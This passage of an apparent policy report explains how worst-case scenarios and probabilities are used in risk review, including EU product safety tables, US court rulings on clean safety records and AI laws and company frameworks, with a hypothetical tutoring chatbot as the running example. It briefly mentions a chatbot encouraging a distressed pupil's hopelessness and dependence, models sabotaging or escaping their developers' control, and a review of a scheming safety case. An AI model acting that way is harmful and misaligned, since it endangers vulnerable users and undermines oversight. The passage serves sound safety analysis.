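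Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. That doesn't explain the result of another experiment, which involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second scenario was less likely, but its average estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47% compared with 0.14%. The invasion gave people a reason for the breakdown.

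The tutor's scenario has the same appeal. The lonely pupil, the late-night conversations and the missed hint explain each other so well that a reader may forget to multiply the probabilities of the steps. Asking about numbers of people instead of probabilities can help. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25% when they were asked how many of 100 people fitted each description. A reviewer might ask how many of 1,000 pupils who confide in the chatbot would reach each step.

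Strong feelings can also make people less attentive to probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock.

| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

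When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, people offered 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. The pattern was similar for pleasant outcomes. Given a free choice, 70% preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star, but when each prize came with only a 1% chance, 65% preferred the kiss. The choices were hypothetical, so the exact amounts mean little. But *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed a wider range of research and also concluded that emotional reactions to a risk often differ from people's considered assessment of it.

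A child's death provokes far stronger feelings than a small shock, so a reviewer who has just read the tutor's scenario might recommend the same precautions whether the chance of death was one in 100 or one in 100,000. The reviewer might also undervalue a safeguard that cuts that chance by 90%, because the death would still be possible.

### Sunstein's criticism and the reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this pattern "probability neglect". His *Probability Neglect* (2002) argues that when people focus on a frightening outcome, they demand protection from it with little regard for how unlikely it is, and governments may respond with expensive rules that achieve little. His *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) adds that precautions can have worst cases of their own. A principle of always avoiding the worst outcome would then forbid both releasing the tutor and withholding it, so it gives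 no guidance.

Defenders of worst-case thinking reply that nobody knows the probabilities for a new technology well enough to rely on them. Estimates of AI risk support this view. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Language models gave much more consistent answers, averaging 10.2%, but this agreement isn't evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the models were trained on much of the same text. Reactor experts in the 1960s disagreed even more widely about the chance of a major accident.

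Sunstein accepts part of this reply. When nobody can assign probabilities, it may be sensible to choose the option with the least bad worst case, provided that the outcome to be avoided is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up too much. The tutor's maker could use this reasoning to justify testing how every update handles conversations about suicide, because the tests are cheap and harm no one. Pupils would lose much more if a school withdrew the tutor, so the school should first have at least a rough estimate of how likely the worst case is.

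A rough estimate can be enough to decide on a safeguard, even when experts disagree by a factor of 100. Hiring the staff to read risky conversations is worth the cost if the chance of a death is above 4% a year. If the experts' estimates run from 0.01% to 1%, all are below 4%, and the company can spend its money on another safeguard. If they run from 0.1% to 10%, the decision depends on which experts the company believes. It could hire the staff for a trial period and use what they find to narrow the range.

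### The American worst-case rule

The United States once made worst-case analysis a legal duty. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees these reviews, issued a rule for cases in which an agency lacked important information and couldn't get it, or could get it only at exorbitant cost. If the agency wanted to go ahead anyway, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable the worst case was.

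The rule didn't specify how to construct a worst case, or how unlikely an event had to be before an agency could ignore it. In 1983 the council proposed guidance that set a minimum probability. Some people objected that a minimum would weaken the study of rare disasters, and the council withdrew the proposal the following year.

In 1986, the Council on Environmental Quality abolished agencies' duty to carry out worst-case analysis. The council (1986) still wanted agencies to admit what they didn't know and to assess serious harms despite the gaps, but it had decided that worst-case analysis was a poor way to achieve this and could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Critics had pointed out that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, had told the council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis".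 The council also complained that lawsuits were forcing agencies to spend time and money on analyses that decision-makers didn't find useful. Most commenters supported the change, but businesses had sent 81 of the 184 comments, and a minority strongly opposed it.

Under the new rule, an agency that couldn't get the information had to do four things:

1. State that the information was incomplete or unavailable.
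2. Explain why it mattered.
3. Summarise the credible scientific evidence.
4. Evaluate the likely effects with methods that scientists generally accept.

Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't pure conjecture.

A dispute over a ski resort took the question to the Supreme Court. The Forest Service had approved plans for a resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State, without knowing how badly nearby development would affect a herd of mule deer. An appeals court ordered a worst-case analysis, reasoning that the 1978 rule only wrote down what earlier court decisions already required. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Earlier decisions had required agencies to describe uncertain effects, but not to do so through a worst-case analysis.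 The justices also found that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reasons for changing its rule. They held that the Act didn't require the old rule, but not that the rule had been unlawful.

Five weeks before the ruling, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation*, a law review article, calls the timing ironic and notes that the spill overwhelmed efforts to contain it. The accident is a good reason to keep rare disasters in an analysis, but a weaker argument for the 1978 rule. Tankers had run aground before, so the 1986 rule would also have required an agency to consider a large spill. The Council on Environmental Quality removed all its regulations on environmental reviews in 2025, for reasons unrelated to worst cases.

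The critics' point about adding variables also applies to AI. A reviewer can always make the tutor's scenario worse by having the pupil persuade a friend to join in, and then a whole class. Each addition makes the scenario more severe and more gripping, but it also multiplies the probability by another number below one. A reviewer who writes down that number and the evidence for it will soon notice when an addition has no evidence to support it.

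## How product safety law uses scenarios and clean records

Product safety authorities in the European Union write scenarios for hammers, toys and folding chairs and give each step a probability, usually before the product has hurt anyone. A reviewer can apply the same method to the tutoring chatbot. American judges face a related problem in injury lawsuits, where they often have to decide whether a manufacturer can tell the jury that nobody had complained before.

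### The European injury scenario

The authorities use the method to decide when to send a warning through Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous consumer products. The fullest explanation of it is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which contains guidelines for assessors. They work in three steps:

1. Describe how the product's hazard injures someone, and grade the injury from 1 to 4.
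2. Estimate the probability of each step in the scenario, and multiply the estimates.
3. Look up the severity and the probability in a table to find the level of risk.

The severity grades depend on how much medical treatment the person needs and how fully they recover.

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First aid is enough, and the person usually recovers completely | A pinched finger |
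| 2 | The person may have to visit a hospital but seldom has to stay, and more or less recovers within six months | A broken finger |
| 3 | The person normally needs a hospital stay, and has problems for more than six months or permanently loses some function | A lost finger |
| 4 | The harm is or could be fatal, or causes more than about 10% disability | Electrocution |

The second table gives the level of risk. This version has been in force since December 2024, and the examples from 2019 give the same results under it.

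| Probability over the product's lifetime | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
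| More than 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

One of the Commission's examples is a hammer with a weak head that has a one in 10 chance of breaking during the hammer's lifetime. If it breaks, a piece has a one in 10 chance of hitting the user, a one in 3 chance of then hitting the user's head, and a one in 20 chance of then hitting an eye. The whole scenario has a probability of one in 6,000. Blindness in one eye is severity 3, which at this probability makes the risk high. *Safety Gate*, a guide from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, notes that this result would not require an alert, but authorities would still have to act against the hammer.

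The Commission wants assessors to use "reasonable worst cases", which resemble the plausible worst case but are less open to dispute. An assessor may include even a far-fetched scenario, because its tiny probability will keep the risk low.

### Why the most severe scenario may not decide

Most products can hurt people in several ways. The assessor finds the risk of each scenario separately, and the highest counts as the product's risk.

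The scenario with the highest risk is often the one with the worst injury. The European Commission gives the example of a cover for electrical sockets that comes off when someone pulls out a plug. A child who then pokes a metal object into the socket is three times as likely to suffer a minor burn as to die, but the burn counts as a low risk and the death as a serious one.

A milder injury can also rank as the higher risk if it is much more likely. In the table, a death with a probability of one in 500,000 is a medium risk, while a broken finger with a probability of one in 500 is a high risk. The Commission argues that an assessor who looked only at the worst injury would be assessing the hazard, not the risk. Under the German criticality matrix, which leaves out probability, the death would rank above the broken finger.

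Assessors also don't add the risks of different scenarios together. They could easily write hundreds of scenarios for any product, and the total would grow with each one. The estimates are also rough and often deliberately cautious, so adding them would add up the overestimates. The Commission notes that neighbouring levels of probability differ by a factor of ten, so it would normally take many scenarios to reach the next level. Several risks in one product can still justify a stronger response. For example, an authority might order a recall when a single risk would only have led it to stop sales.

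### No presumption of low risk

The European Commission tells assessors that the product they are assessing will normally not have caused an accident yet. It adds that having no accidents, few accidents or only minor ones "should not be taken as a presumption of low risk".

The guidelines give several reasons to distrust accident statistics. Some statistics record only the type of product and not the model. People may not report minor accidents, and the manufacturer may have changed the design since the figures were collected. When accidents fit a scenario, the assessor may raise the scenario's probability. When nobody knows of any accidents, the Commission suggests asking the manufacturer, but this doesn't help much if the manufacturer has no good way of learning about them.

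Assessors can still use a clean record as evidence. The Commission accepts that accident statistics can help estimate a probability, but assessors must first examine how complete the statistics are.

### What changed in 2024

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) made the core of the method binding from 13 December 2024. Authorities still write scenarios, use the same four grades of severity, multiply the probabilities and act on the highest risk. The main changes are:

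- A scenario has at least three steps and at most five, and must follow the shortest path to harm, because each step can reduce the probability considerably. The 2019 scenarios for the lost finger and the electrocuted child have seven steps each, so an assessor would now have to shorten them.
- The hazard can lead to an "adverse effect" on someone's health instead of an accident.
- A second severity scale covers harm to other interests, such as property and the environment, for products that fall under the EU's more specific laws.
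- Authorities can presume a serious risk in some cases without an individual assessment. Examples are toys for children under three that contain small parts, and products that a company has voluntarily recalled.

An authority can also presume a serious risk if the probable harm is severity 3 or 4 and either users can't reasonably protect themselves or the company hasn't properly told them how. A distressed teenager is badly placed to take precautions against a chatbot, but the authority could apply this presumption to the tutor only after showing that such severe harm was probable.

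The 2024 regulation omits the sentence about the absence of accidents and the advice against adding risks, but it doesn't contradict either. Authorities must include known accidents in an alert, but nothing in the binding criteria lets them lower the level of risk because they know of no accidents. The sentence about accidents is still good advice on how to estimate a probability.

### The tutoring chatbot in the table

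To apply the table to the tutor, the reviewer has to choose a lifetime for the product. Here we assume each pupil uses it for three years. The probabilities below are invented and apply to one pupil over that time.

| Scenario | Steps and their probabilities | Overall probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil dies | Hints at wanting to die (1/200); the filter misses it and the chatbot agrees that things look hopeless (1/10); no adult finds out (1/2); the pupil dies by suicide but would otherwise have lived (1/100) | 1 in 400,000 | 4 | Medium |
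| A pupil develops an anxiety disorder | Starts confiding in the chatbot at night (1/20); the chatbot encourages this and the pupil withdraws from other people (1/2); the pupil needs a doctor's help for a few months (1/20) | 1 in 800 | 2 | High |

The anxiety scenario is milder but more common, and its higher risk makes the tutor a high-risk product. A company that then worked only on anxiety would neglect the worst case. The European Commission anticipates this problem and allows authorities to act on a lower risk if the product could kill someone, even if death is extremely unlikely.

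The table also leaves out the number of users. If 200,000 pupils used the tutor for three years, the company should expect 250 cases of anxiety and an average of 0.5 deaths, which means about a 39% chance of at least one death. Few parents would call that a medium risk. The Commission deliberately leaves sales figures out of the probability, but asks authorities to consider them when deciding what to do. A reviewer of a popular AI product should therefore report the expected number of injuries alongside the risk level.

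The rule against adding risks can also mislead. Suppose there were five independent ways for the tutor to cause a death, each with a probability of one in 400,000. Their combined probability would be about one in 80,000, which would raise the risk of a death from medium to high. The reviewer should therefore combine the probabilities of separate routes to the same harm.

For uncertain estimates, the Commission recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor changes a figure and checks whether the level of risk changes. In one of its examples, seeds decorating a candle could catch fire and give off fumes that cause fatal poisoning. The risk remains serious when the probability of one step is reduced from 5% to 0.1%, so the assessor can be fairly confident in that rating, whereas the results for the tutor are much less stable.

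| Scenario | Ten times less likely | Original estimate | Ten times more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil dies | Low | Medium | High |
| A pupil develops an anxiety disorder | Medium | High | Serious |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how often a chatbot makes a lonely pupil ill. When plausible estimates lead to different risk levels, the Commission suggests choosing the higher level to be safe, which would classify the tutor as a serious risk. It would be better to improve the estimate.

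The clean record can help the reviewer a little, depending on the reporting rate. If the 250 cases of anxiety were spread evenly over three years, about 42 would have happened in the first six months. At a reporting rate of 6%, the company should have received 2.5 complaints, and the chance of receiving none would be only 8%, so the reviewer would have good reason to lower the estimate. At a reporting rate of 1%, the chance of receiving none would be 66%, and the record would be weak evidence. The record is almost no evidence about deaths at either rate, because the expected number in six months is only 0.08.

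### Where the method fits psychological harm badly

The risk level for anxiety also depends on how severe the reviewer judges it to be. At a probability of one in 800, an injury of severity 1 is a low risk, severity 2 is a high risk and severity 3 is a serious risk.

To help with grading, the European Commission's 2019 guidelines list 24 types of injury, including cuts, fractures, burns and hearing loss. The list does not include depression, anxiety, eating disorders or dependence. The closest type is "neurological disorders", whose only example is an epileptic seizure.

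The general definitions don't make clear which severity level applies to a pupil who is depressed for a year and sees a therapist but never goes to hospital. The illness lasts too long for severity 2, which covers up to six months, but severity 3 normally involves a hospital stay. The reviewer has to choose, and in this example the choice determines whether the risk is high or serious. The scale for other kinds of harm would be easier to use, because it depends only on how reversible the harm is and whether a specialist is needed to remedy it. The Commission wrote that scale for interests such as property and the environment, but a reviewer could use it here and explain why.

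The age groups in the guidelines cause a similar problem. The guidelines class children up to 14 as vulnerable, so a fifteen-year-old counts as an ordinary consumer unless the assessor finds another reason to class them as vulnerable, such as inexperience.

Cause and effect are also harder to establish for the tutor than for a hammer. When a flying piece of metal blinds a user, the cause is clear, but the last step of the tutor's worst case requires estimating how many pupils would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently. Gradual harm was especially hard to fit into the 2019 method, which was designed around accidents. The newer wording about an adverse effect can cover a pupil who becomes dependent over several months.

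### Twenty-six years without a reported claim

In 1979, on his third day as a refuse collector in Arizona, Jerry Jones was riding on the side of a truck through a narrow alley. The driver turned sharply, and Jones's leg was caught between the truck and a fence. He sued Pak-Mor, which had built the truck's rubbish compactor, because its design left so little standing room that workers stuck out past the side of the truck. Pak-Mor wanted its president to testify that customers had used thousands of these machines for 26 years and nobody had reported a similar injury.

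In *Jones v. Pak-Mor Mfg. Co.* (1985), the trial judge refused to let the jury hear that there had been no earlier accidents. Arizona's courts had sometimes let juries hear about earlier accidents, but never about their absence. The Arizona Supreme Court abandoned this blanket ban as illogical, reasoning that safety history can be relevant whether it is good or bad.

Pak-Mor lost anyway. The justices reasoned that when a witness knows of no accidents, either there were none or the witness never heard about them. For example, injured workers might have claimed compensation through their employers without telling the manufacturer. A company therefore has to show that it would probably have known about any accidents. It could survey its customers, run a department that tracks safety, collect data from government agencies, or arrange for dealers and insurers to pass on reports. Pak-Mor had offered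 no such evidence, and Jones had found at least one earlier accident. The justices advised judges to reject, in general, testimony that amounts to "we have never heard of any accidents".

The justices also considered how their decision would affect manufacturers. Jones had argued that courts should always exclude clean records because this would encourage safer products. The justices thought it would discourage companies from learning about accidents, since they could never use a good record in their defence. Allowing only well-documented records gives companies a reason to collect information about accidents. An AI company that wants credit for its clean record would have the same reason to look for harm.

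### Three conditions and four concerns

A similar case reached a federal appeals court twenty years later. Paul Forrest was clearing a paper jam at a mill in 1999 when his arm was pulled between two rollers weighing several tons each. Beloit, the machine's manufacturer, kept no records of accidents or safety complaints. It asked two of the mill's long-serving employees, who said they knew of no earlier accident on the machine. Beloit's lawyer told the jury that Forrest's was the only known accident in 36 years, and the jury found for the company.

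In the Third Circuit's *Forrest v. Beloit Corporation* (2005), the appeals court ordered a new trial. The judges observed that courts usually require a company to meet three conditions before it can use a clean record:

- Similarity: the record concerns substantially identical products that people used in similar circumstances.
- Breadth: the company can show how many products it sold and how much people used them.
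- Awareness: the company would probably have known about any earlier accidents.

Beloit had sold the machine to many customers over several decades but offered evidence about only one of them, so nobody could tell whether the history of that customer's machine was typical.

The judges drew four concerns about such evidence from the Arizona decision:

1. A witness may not know about accidents that did happen.
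2. An injured person can hardly disprove a general claim that there were no accidents, especially if the company kept no records.
3. There is always a first victim.
4. A record of injuries leaves out near misses and lucky escapes.

The judges added that someone who escapes injury by luck may not even realise they were in danger.

Samuel Alito, who joined the Supreme Court a few months later, agreed with the result. He noted that nobody had asked one of the employees whether he would have heard about accidents that happened while he was away.

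### Records that courts accepted

Other companies have met the conditions, including Honda. According to the legal reporting site Leagle, a Honda Accord stalled on a motorway and another car hit it from behind, injuring a passenger. In the resulting case, the court allowed Honda to show that nearly 1.9 million cars had contained the same feature over eight years.

In *Spino v. John S. Tilley Ladder Co* (1997), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania heard the case of a woman who fell from a household ladder and said one of its legs had split. The manufacturer had sold more than 100,000 ladders of that type. The trial judge examined its log of complaints and claims, found it comprehensive, and let the company's president testify that it contained no similar case. The log could have missed injuries that nobody reported, but the judge left the jury to decide how much that mattered. The justices approved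 the judge's decision to allow the testimony, but stressed that the record didn't prove the ladder was safe.

The Third Circuit lists further examples. The last column of this table gives the rule-of-three result for each accepted record, assuming that the company heard about every accident.

| Product | Record | Court's decision | Highest accident rate per product that fits the record |
|---|---|---|---|
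| Cars | Nearly 1.9 million over eight years | Accepted | 1 in 630,000 |
| Household ladders | More than 100,000 | Accepted | 1 in 33,000 |
| Satellite dishes | 4,000 identical dishes | Accepted | 1 in 1,300 |
| Wood saws | 87 similar machines over 15 years | Accepted | 1 in 29 |
| Shotguns | Guns sold since 1980, without proof that they had the same trigger mechanism | Refused | Not calculated |
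| Forklifts | Trucks whose users may have charged the batteries differently | Refused | Not calculated |

The accepted records vary widely in strength. The record of 87 saws is compatible with an accident on one machine in 29. When a court accepts a record, it decides only that the jury may consider it. A reviewer can use the three conditions to reject a worthless record, but still has to calculate how much a good one shows.

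### Would the tutor's record pass?

Breadth, awareness and similarity are the legal counterparts of exposure, the reporting rate and the resemblance between past and future use.

In a dispute about a pupil in crisis, only the 300 or so pupils who told the chatbot something dangerous would count, even though its record of 200,000 users over six months is much broader than the record of 87 saws.

Similarity depends on what the company has changed. If it replaced the underlying model, it could use the older record only by showing that both versions behave alike. The shotgun manufacturer failed for much the same reason. The company would also have to show that earlier users resembled the injured pupil in age and in how they used the tutor.

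The tutor's record is weakest on awareness, because the company has only an inbox for complaints. That puts the company much closer to Pak-Mor's position than to the ladder manufacturer's, and a court applying these rules would probably exclude the record. The user surveys and staff reviews suggested earlier would make the record more likely to be admitted, as would a log of every complaint, including those the company dismissed.

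### Which AI products the rules cover

These rules apply to the tutor only where the law treats it as a product. The European Union's *General Product Safety Regulation* (Regulation (EU) 2023/988) defines a product as any item, paid for or free, that consumers are likely to use. Before putting a product on the market, the manufacturer must analyze its risks. Anyone assessing its safety must consider vulnerable users such as children and, where relevant, the product's ability to learn and change.

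The definition of a product in the EU's General Product Safety Regulation doesn't mention software. According to *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, most people therefore thought the regulation covered software only as part of a physical product. The European Commission disagreed in November 2024. A year later, its *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) explicitly included chatbots and gave depression, anxiety and poor sleep as examples of harm that a product should not cause. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, considers the inclusion of pure software questionable because of how the regulation came about. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

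If the Commission is right, the regulation covers the tutor, at least for risks that more specific laws such as the EU AI Act don't address. The company would then have to consider pupils' mental health before it sold the product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive concerns compensation after an injury. It expressly includes software, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the damage. *EU's General Product Safety Regulation* (2024), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the new rules also allow claims for psychological harm that a doctor can recognise. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The tutor has been on sale for six months, so the older rules cover its current version, though a substantial change could bring it under the new ones.

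The United Kingdom's approach is narrower. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item, so it covers a talking toy with a chatbot inside but not a tutor that exists only as an app. Northern Ireland is a partial exception because the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies there, according to the British government's *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*.

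The question has reached US courts in a case much like the tutor's worst case. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations.

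At that early stage the judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but if they follow it, a family suing over the tutor would have a stronger case about the missing alert to an adult than about any particular sentence the tutor wrote.

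## How worst-case scenarios enter the review of AI systems

If product safety law covers chatbots at all, it does so under the same general rules as other consumer products. Lawmakers have also written rules specifically for AI, and the largest AI companies have published their own safety policies. No single law sets out a complete review, but together these laws and policies cover most of the steps. A reviewer classifies the system, writes scenarios, sets a limit on acceptable risk, tests the system against that limit, decides whether to release it, and reopens the decision when the evidence changes.

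Some of the rules don't apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delayed only the article on fining them, by a year.

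| Rules | Who must follow them | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as education and employment | Mainly the companies that provide the systems | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Mainly the companies that provide the systems | 2 August 2028 |
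| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | 1 January 2027 |

### Classifying the system

Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The EU bans uses in the top tier and leaves those in the bottom tier largely unregulated. A use of AI usually counts as high-risk because it appears on a list in the Act.

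For education, the list covers systems that decide who gets a place, evaluate what pupils have learned, judge which level of education suits someone, or watch for cheating in tests. The tutoring chatbot would probably be high-risk if it graded pupils' work to decide what they should study next. If it only answered questions, it would probably fall outside the list, even though its worst-case scenario comes from those conversations. A product's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean its potential for harm is low. The European Commission has to review the list every year, so the tutor's classification could change.

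An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product. White & Case notes that, since the amendments, software that only assists users doesn't automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. This test is closer to worst-case analysis, because the company has to consider what would happen if the software failed.

For general-purpose models, the law uses size as a rough substitute for harm potential. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 and places its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

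### Scenarios under the EU rules

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the amended text, sets out the risk management duty for providers of high-risk systems. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures to reduce them. They must also consider what they learn after release and whether children are likely to be affected.

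The estimate has to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose. The Act defines such misuse as any use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour (quoted in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*). A pupil who confides in the tutor at night is misusing it in this sense, though the pupil has done nothing wrong. If the tutor were high-risk, its maker would have to include such conversations in the analysis.

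The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should warn about foreseeable misuse in the instructions, but they don't have to give the system extra training to deal with it. The tutor's maker might therefore comply by using a better filter and warning schools, without making the model less agreeable.

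Article 9 doesn't mention scenarios, so a provider could probably satisfy it with a list of risks and no account of how each would lead to harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers sign it voluntarily as a way to show that they comply with the Act. For models with systemic risk, signatories commit to these steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks, always including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
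2. Develop scenarios for each risk, in suitable number and detail.
3. Model how the risk could lead to harm, building on the scenarios and using state-of-the-art methods.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words.
5. Compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk.

The code thus requires both scenarios and probabilities, as Touzet and colleagues recommend. But a pupil's suicide doesn't fit easily into any of the four compulsory categories. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes systemic risk more broadly, as including serious consequences for public health and increasing with a model's reach. A developer whose model talks to millions of distressed people could reasonably add the risk of suicide to its list, but it would first have to recognise that risk.

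### What counts as catastrophic in California and New York

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
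- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature originally set the threshold for "critical harm" in the RAISE Act at 100 people dead or injured. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

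Because California's definition requires a single incident, it would exclude 500 suicides that a model contributed to in 500 separate conversations, even though that is ten times the threshold number of deaths. The definition fits a bomb or a cyberattack much better than small harms repeated across a popular product's many users.

A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and who is responsible. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. New York requires similar frameworks. Neither law requires a company to publish the scenarios themselves, so an outsider may learn that a company considered biological weapons but not which steps it thought plausible.

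### Which scenarios the companies name

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. They revise them often, so the table gives the version.

| Framework | Severe scenarios | What triggers safeguards | How probability enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model, and AI that greatly accelerates research | Capability thresholds, alongside regular reports on overall risk | Mostly in words, such as "very low" |
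| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | A "High" or "Critical" level of capability | No numerical limit |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, accelerated AI research, and misaligned models | A "critical capability level", with an earlier alert threshold | No numerical limit |

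Scenarios help determine where these thresholds lie. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can describe a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm. DeepMind identifies paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. After that, the companies mostly measure capability, which is practical because testers can measure whether a model can explain how to grow a virus far more easily than whether someone will use the model to start an epidemic. But if an analyst leaves out a path at the beginning, later tests won't be designed to detect it.

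### Grades for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, before the latest Anthropic revision listed in the table. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%.

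| Category | What the framework should contain | Median score | Score for combining the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, a search for unknown ones, and models of how risks lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | A limit on acceptable risk, and measurable thresholds based on it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
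| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | All 65 criteria | 18% | 54% |

Risk modelling, the part closest to scenario writing, is in the first category, which has the lowest median. Most companies also scored near zero for committing to look for risks they didn't already know about, and concentrated on fixed categories of risk such as weapons and cyberattacks. A team that analyzes only those risks would probably never write the tutor's scenario.

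The grades measure written commitments, not how safe a company's models are, and a company's actual work may be better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues also judged partly by a standard that some of them had helped to write, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A difference of a few percentage points between two companies therefore means little. These limitations do less to explain the low scores across the whole group, particularly since copying the best existing practices would triple the median.

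### Setting a limit

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that the risk remaining after safeguards be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. Product safety assessors, by contrast, rate scenarios separately and don't add them together. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, either per hazard or overall. A signatory to the code of practice must define its own criteria and justify them.

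Stelling and colleagues expect companies to state their risk limit as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this criterion. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so an outsider couldn't tell when a model had exceeded the limit.

Even the meaning of "severe" varies widely. In 2025 research, DeepMind described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the external reviewers had to write their own definition, because they couldn't assess a claim that a model would not cause severe harm without knowing what the claim covered.

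| Source of the definition | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| The external reviewers | 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

OpenAI's financial threshold is more than a hundred times California's, so a company could comply with its own policy and still cause what the law defines as a catastrophe.

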